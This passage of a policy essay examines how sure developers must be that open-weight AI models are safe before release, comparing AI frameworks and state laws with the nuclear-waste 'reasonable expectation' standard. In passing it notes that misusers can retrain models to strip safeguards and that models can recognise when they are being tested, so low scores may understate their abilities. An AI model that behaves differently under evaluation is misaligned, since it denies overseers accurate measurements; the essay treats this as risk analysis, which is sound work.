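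### What recent frameworks ask for

The most detailed guidance is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026), published in November by a Chinese safety organization and a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It describes worst-case retraining tests as necessary before release. It also recommends that developers give auditors full access to the weights, compare the model with existing ones, and test it again if they change its training, tools or release plans.

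The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model if its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has modified the model. They should restrict a yellow-zone model or release it in stages. They should suspend the release of a red-zone model. Because nobody can control an open-weight model after release, the framework treats it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

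Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's own service, and Z.AI published the weights last. Z.AI could withdraw the model until it published the weights. This makes staging useful, but only if the developer is willing to stop when an early stage reveals a problem.

The framework calls for the most intensive testing when an open-weight model exceeds the best closed ones, and for simplified testing when it is well below them. This is a weakness because, as closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous abilities could qualify for lighter testing. The red zone provides some protection because its limits are fixed, but a developer that has run only simplified tests may not discover that its model exceeds them.

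In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also reject a simple choice between open and closed. They propose several levels of access and would allow open release only with credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks effectively. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to use the tests they would use for a closed model and add tests that account for retraining. They also caution that nobody knows how well the available safeguards work against real misusers. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, international scientists who agreed on research priorities in Singapore in 2026 also considered these risks urgent.

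### Which developers publish their reasoning

A safety case, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, applies to a system in a given setting. Such a case is hard to write for an open-weight model because the developer does not choose the setting. The case has to cover both a hospital using the model as published and a criminal group using a retrained copy.

Nobody appears to have surveyed which developers write such arguments, but some of their practices are public.

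| Developer | What it did or published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss, 2025) | Published worst-case tests, comparisons with other models, the limits of its methods and the conclusion of its internal review |
| Z.AI (GLM-5.3, 2026) | Had selected partners test the model before it published the weights |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026) | Published an account of how it measured and reduced hacking ability, in a launch post rather than a technical report |
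| Meta (as of July 2025) | Had a safety framework, but published no assessment of its newest open-weight models against it |
| Mistral (as of July 2025) | Published a framework for screening users' requests, without further tests of dangerous capability |

OpenAI came closest to a safety case. It asked whether someone intent on misuse could retrain gpt-oss to reach "High" capability and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and it gave evidence for both answers. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the tests, covered only biology and hacking and did not try to determine the overall risk of release. They warned that the model might have unintended effects in areas they had not measured.

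Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported deliberately retraining it to be harmful as a test before release. Most technical reports for such models did not mention tests of modified versions. Several developers have said they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the result.

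This makes developers' claims hard to check before release. Moonshot announced the reduction in hacking ability about ten days before the date it had promised for the weights. Maier noted that nobody outside the company could verify its numbers until it published them. Once the weights are public, outside researchers can repeat the tests and retrain the model. If they find that the developer was wrong, the developer can use the finding for its next model but cannot recall the released one.

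## Could reasonable expectation be the test for released AI models?

Nobody can recall published weights, so a law on open release would have to settle how sure the developer must be beforehand that the model is safe. California lawmakers tried three standards in one bill in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. State laws passed since then require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, but do not set a standard of proof.

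### California's three attempts

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million in computing. It aimed to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's legislative analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an early version let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability.

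By June the bill used "reasonable assurance," the phrase the NRC took from reactor licensing, and defined it only as less than "full certainty or practical certainty." To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to give this assurance before training the model, when there was nothing to test yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce calling this a "catch-22."

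The committee removed the exemption and applied the phrase to the developer's written safety plan. The plan had to provide reasonable assurance that neither the model nor a modified copy would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The committee also doubted that a developer could vouch for copies that other people had retrained. The bill made the original developer responsible for a copy unless the retraining took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly a third of the minimum for a model to be covered. OpenAI had reported that its models began to change their behavior after retraining on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A third of the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4 is about 20 million times as many.

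In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, gives two reasons for the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Nobody can foresee every harm, because models can behave in unexpected ways, and reasonable care is already the most common standard in injury lawsuits.

EPA had also argued that a standard of proof should allow for what nobody can know in advance. But reasonable expectation still concerns the result, because the regulator must be satisfied that the repository will meet the limits, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer runs every test that a careful competitor would run, and the results are too mixed to tell whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The developer has arguably taken reasonable care, but a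 regulator could not reasonably expect the model to be safe. The amended bill partly addressed this problem by separately banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, though it did not say how strong the evidence had to be.

The amendments also barred California's attorney general from suing until critical harm was imminent or had occurred, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. A lawsuit at that stage might still shut down a model on a company's own computers, but it could not retrieve published weights.

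Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. An expert working group then did preparatory work for a narrower law, SB 53, according to a 2025 account by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. The developer must also provide a summary of its risk assessments by the time a new model comes out. The law covers open-weight releases because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a good-faith statement that was reasonable in the circumstances does not break this rule.

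This last provision sets a standard for what a company says about its model. A company could comply by reporting honestly that it had weak evidence of safety and was releasing the model anyway, unless its own framework ruled that out. If a company wrote "reasonable expectation" into its framework, the state could hold the company to it. But the company could later weaken the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

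New York came closer to a binding test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally barred a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, Hochul signed amendments, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

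Hochul had a point about specificity, since the original act neither defined "unreasonable risk" nor explained how to show there was none. The repository rules address both problems by setting a numerical limit and describing acceptable proof. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) favored keeping the ban and letting agencies develop more detailed standards. New York kept part of that idea by letting its Department of Financial Services write rules under the amended act.

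Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a test of the result. Developers who sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities. The code is voluntary, though it helps companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Özcan and colleagues note that the code puts more weight on safeguards and documentation before release because developers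 can hardly monitor open-weight models afterward.

| Text | Test before release | Who applies it first |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | The developer, with outside auditors from 2028 |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Reasonable care, plus a ban on unreasonable risk | The developer, with outside auditors |
| RAISE Act as first passed | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer |
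| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's own framework says | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Acceptable systemic risk, with a safety margin | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| Part 63, Yucca Mountain | Reasonable expectation of meeting dose limits | The NRC |

### Does EPA's reason hold for released weights?

None of these AI rules refers to nuclear waste, so applying the repository standard to them is a thought experiment. In it, the law would let a company publish a model's weights only if a regulator had a reasonable expectation, on the full record, that the release would not enable a mass-casualty attack.

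EPA justified its standard by arguing that after a repository closes, nobody can confirm the predictions or correct a mistake. The point about correction also applies to released weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that if a developer discovers after release that a model is too dangerous, protection must come from the wider "ecosystem." For example, software companies might fix the flaws that the model can exploit, and DNA suppliers might check orders more carefully.

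The point about confirmation is much weaker for released models. Nobody today can check a repository's predictions about the year 50,000, but outside researchers can start retraining a model on the day its weights appear, so they could check a developer's predictions within months. Suppose developers predicted for each of ten released models, with 90 percent confidence, that nobody would push it past a stated danger level within a year. If outsiders did so with four of the ten, the developers were probably overconfident, because predictions that deserved 90 percent confidence would fail four or more times in ten only about 1.3 percent of the time. A regulator could then demand more evidence for the next release.

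Predictions about harm are harder to confirm than predictions about abilities, because a developer cannot see who uses a downloaded model and a group planning an attack will keep quiet about it. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. It is weak evidence when the feared event is rare. If a release created a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of two years without one.

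A regulator could also reasonably ask for more evidence before a model is released than before a repository is sealed. More years of tests would cover hardly any of a repository's compliance period, whereas a six-month delay could cover much of the time in which outsiders learn to modify a new model. During the delay, the developer could let several outside teams retrain the model on secure computers. Postponing a release also does less harm in one respect than postponing a repository. The waste already exists and has to stay somewhere, while a developer can usually still offer the model through its own service, though people who need to run or modify it themselves would have to wait.

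### Which characteristics carry over

The first characteristic of reasonable expectation is that it requires less than absolute proof, and this carries over easily to released AI models. The June version of SB 1047 already had a similar clause. At Yucca Mountain, DOE also had to do the studies it reasonably could. The equivalent for a developer would be to try retraining its model to cause harm. An expert panel's opinion that retraining would probably fail would not be an adequate substitute.

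The allowance for greater uncertainty over time also applies to released AI models. Just as DOE could not assume that today's dry climate would last, a developer should not assume that people will use a model only with today's software and training methods.

The rule against leaving out things that are hard to quantify may be the most useful of the four. Developers can measure a model's test scores much more easily than they can estimate how many people would misuse it, how skilled those people would be, or how they might help one another. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. It points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An estimate that treated each group separately would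 miss this risk.

The fourth characteristic, studying the full range of reasonable values rather than only the extremes, needs the most change because people will look for the best way to misuse a model, whereas rain does not seek out the weakest waste package. Suppose one in every 100 ways of retraining a model would make it dangerous. After 299 independent attempts with randomly chosen methods, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one has succeeded. The same arithmetic requires about 299 curves at WIPP. The average over all methods, 1 percent, would badly understate this risk.

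EPA's objection to worst-case values still applies to conditions that misusers do not control. For example, they cannot choose how many DNA suppliers check customers' orders, so an analyst could use a realistic range for that number. Misusers do choose how to retrain the model, so the analyst should assume they use the most effective known method. Assuming the worst value for everything would repeat the mistake EPA described and could block almost any release.

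### Is there a defensible range for future abilities?

At Yucca Mountain, EPA thought DOE could estimate future climates from past ones. A developer could similarly measure how much earlier open-weight models' scores on dangerous tasks rose in the year after release, as people found better tools and training methods. If the gains ranged from 5 to 30 points, the developer might assume a similar range for its next model and add some margin.

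This might be defensible for a year or two, but the record is short and a single new method can make it obsolete. For example, if Maier is right that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, anyone who judged that base by K3's low hacking score would have greatly underestimated what it could do. Few misusers could match Moonshot's training, but its methods may become cheaper and spread.

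Safeguards are no easier to predict. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making it "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. The framework therefore recommends reporting wider uncertainty for an open-weight model than for one available only through a company's own service.

The framework also describes deliberate attacks on a model as a source of "tighter upper bounds" on what misusers could do. This overstates what the attacks show, because a better team might get a higher score. A series of failed attacks by strong, independent teams makes a much higher score less likely but does not rule one out. Models can also recognize when they are being tested, as the framework notes, so a low score may understate what they can do.

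A regulator could limit the problem by setting a compliance period, such as three years. By then, newer open-weight models may have surpassed the released one, so that it adds little further risk. But the regulator should not count on this, because other developers might stop publishing stronger models for safety reasons, and the old model could then remain the most dangerous one available.

### Counterparts to indicators and analogues

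Repository analysts can avoid guessing about future people by stopping their calculation before estimating radiation dose. Similarly, a developer can measure a model's abilities without estimating how many people someone misusing it might kill.

| Repository evidence | A possible AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Expected deaths or damage from misuse | Requires guesses about future misusers |
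| Flux of radioactivity | Score of a retrained copy on dangerous tasks | A score is not a measure of harm |
| Comparison with natural radioactivity | Comparison with existing models and tools | The baseline rises with each release |
| Performance of one barrier | Cost of defeating one safeguard | Covers only the attacks someone has tried |
| Natural analogue | The record of earlier releases | Earlier models were usually less capable |

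Lawmakers have already had to choose a baseline for comparison. An early version of SB 1047 exempted a model if it scored lower on the relevant tests and was no more capable than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities." This is stricter than the usual comparison with what rivals have published, because the reference model must be safe.

Another clause counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this excluded too many harms. It observed that the law might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could have stabbed people without it. The committee narrowed the clause to publicly available information, but admitted that some of that information might have come from another advanced AI.

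Natural radioactivity stays much the same when someone builds a repository, but each new AI model can become the baseline for the next. California's SB 53 prevents this for risks that come from information. It excludes such risks when the information is already public, but only if people can get it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion by pointing to what a rival's model will already tell people. The exclusion does not deal with abilities such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided.

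A harmless record for weak models is poor evidence about a strong one, much as a natural analogue such as an ore deposit in oxygen-poor rock is poor evidence about Yucca Mountain. Earlier releases are better evidence on narrower questions, such as how soon people publish copies without safeguards. A developer could answer that question by counting such copies of its previous model each week and recording both successful and failed attacks on its safeguards.

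### Three lines of evidence with one assumption

Suppose a developer claims that publishing its model would not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon, and offers three kinds of evidence:

- After the developer retrained the model for harm, its scores stayed below a danger level.
- The retrained model did no better than open-weight models that people can already download.
- Beginners who used the retrained model in a laboratory did no better than beginners with an ordinary search engine.

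These different lines of evidence all depend on the developer having found the model's full abilities. If the developer missed a better way to retrain the model, the scores were too low, the comparison was unfair, and the beginners were using a weaker assistant than real misusers would have. The comparison might still hold if the developer had underestimated the older models just as badly, but we assume here that it does not.

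Suppose all three lines assume that the developer missed nothing important, and there is a 20 percent chance that this assumption is false. If it is true, each line still has a separate 10 percent chance of being unsound. Someone who treated the lines as independent would calculate that each was unsound with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and that all three were unsound with probability 0.28³, or about 2 percent. But if the assumption is false, all three lines are unsound together, so the correct figure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³, or about 20 percent.

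| Evidence | Chance that at least one line is sound |
|---|---|
| Three lines, wrongly treated as unrelated | 97.8% |
| Three lines with the shared assumption | 79.9% |
| The same, plus a fourth line that shares it | 80.0% |
| The same three, after an outside team looks for missed abilities and finds none | 90.8% |
| The same three, plus a weaker but unrelated argument | 94.0% |

The fourth row uses a 60 percent chance that the outside team would find a missed ability. The unrelated argument might be that DNA suppliers would refuse orders a misuser needed. This argument adds more than the outside team does, even with a 30 percent chance of being unsound, because it does not depend on what the model can do.

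These invented numbers measure how well the evidence supports the claim, not the chance of an attack. A regulator applying reasonable expectation could still use the structure of the calculation to ask which single mistake would undermine most of the evidence, and require the developer to test for that mistake first.

### The dispute over safety cases

Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that structured safety arguments could inform company decisions and government regulation. Clymer and colleagues describe in *Safety Cases* (2024) four arguments a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

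Open release weakens the arguments from control and trustworthiness, because misusers can remove a developer's controls and retrain a trustworthy model to behave differently. AI advisers could examine the evidence, but they would face the same uncertainty about future modifications. That leaves inability as the main argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model is unable to help with hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent them, and argues from the model's failures that it lacks the necessary abilities. Like the three lines of evidence above, this argument depends on drawing out the model's best performance.

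Supporters can reply that writing the argument down makes such dependence easier to see. SB 53 requires a summary of assessments and results, but a developer could list results without stating the assumption that connects them to the claim of safety. In a safety case, the developer would have to state that assumption, and a reviewer could then challenge it. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that regulators consider an opposing "risk case," which would give the reviewer a reason to look for what the developer had missed.

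The objection to borrowing reasonable expectation is that engineers and regulators developed it for metal, rock and water, which, unlike people, do not change their behavior in response to a safety case. A published account of failed attacks could show people who want to misuse a model which methods remain untried. Developers might also quote the clause about unavoidable uncertainty whenever a regulator asked for evidence they could have collected, and a company in a hurry to release a model would have a strong incentive to do so.

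This objection is strong against the phrase "reasonable expectation" alone, but weaker against the whole repository standard, which requires a developer to do the studies it reasonably can and include important factors that are hard to measure. But those requirements protect the public only if someone other than the developer can enforce them. DOE cannot approve its own repository, whereas current state laws let a developer decide whether its model is ready. In August 2024, SB 1047's author dropped a proposed state division for frontier models in response to complaints about bureaucracy, but kept outside audits in the bill.

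The states are still working out how to supervise developers. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described California as still deciding how to implement SB 53. That month, New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). But the act does not require New York officials to judge whether a model is safe enough before its release.

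If officials had that job, they could start with OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, ask an independent team to test the model again with other methods, and then decide whether the evidence supported a reasonable expectation of safety in biology and hacking. Moonshot's published account of Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show how well the model can hack after someone else has retrained it, so officials would need to find that out first.
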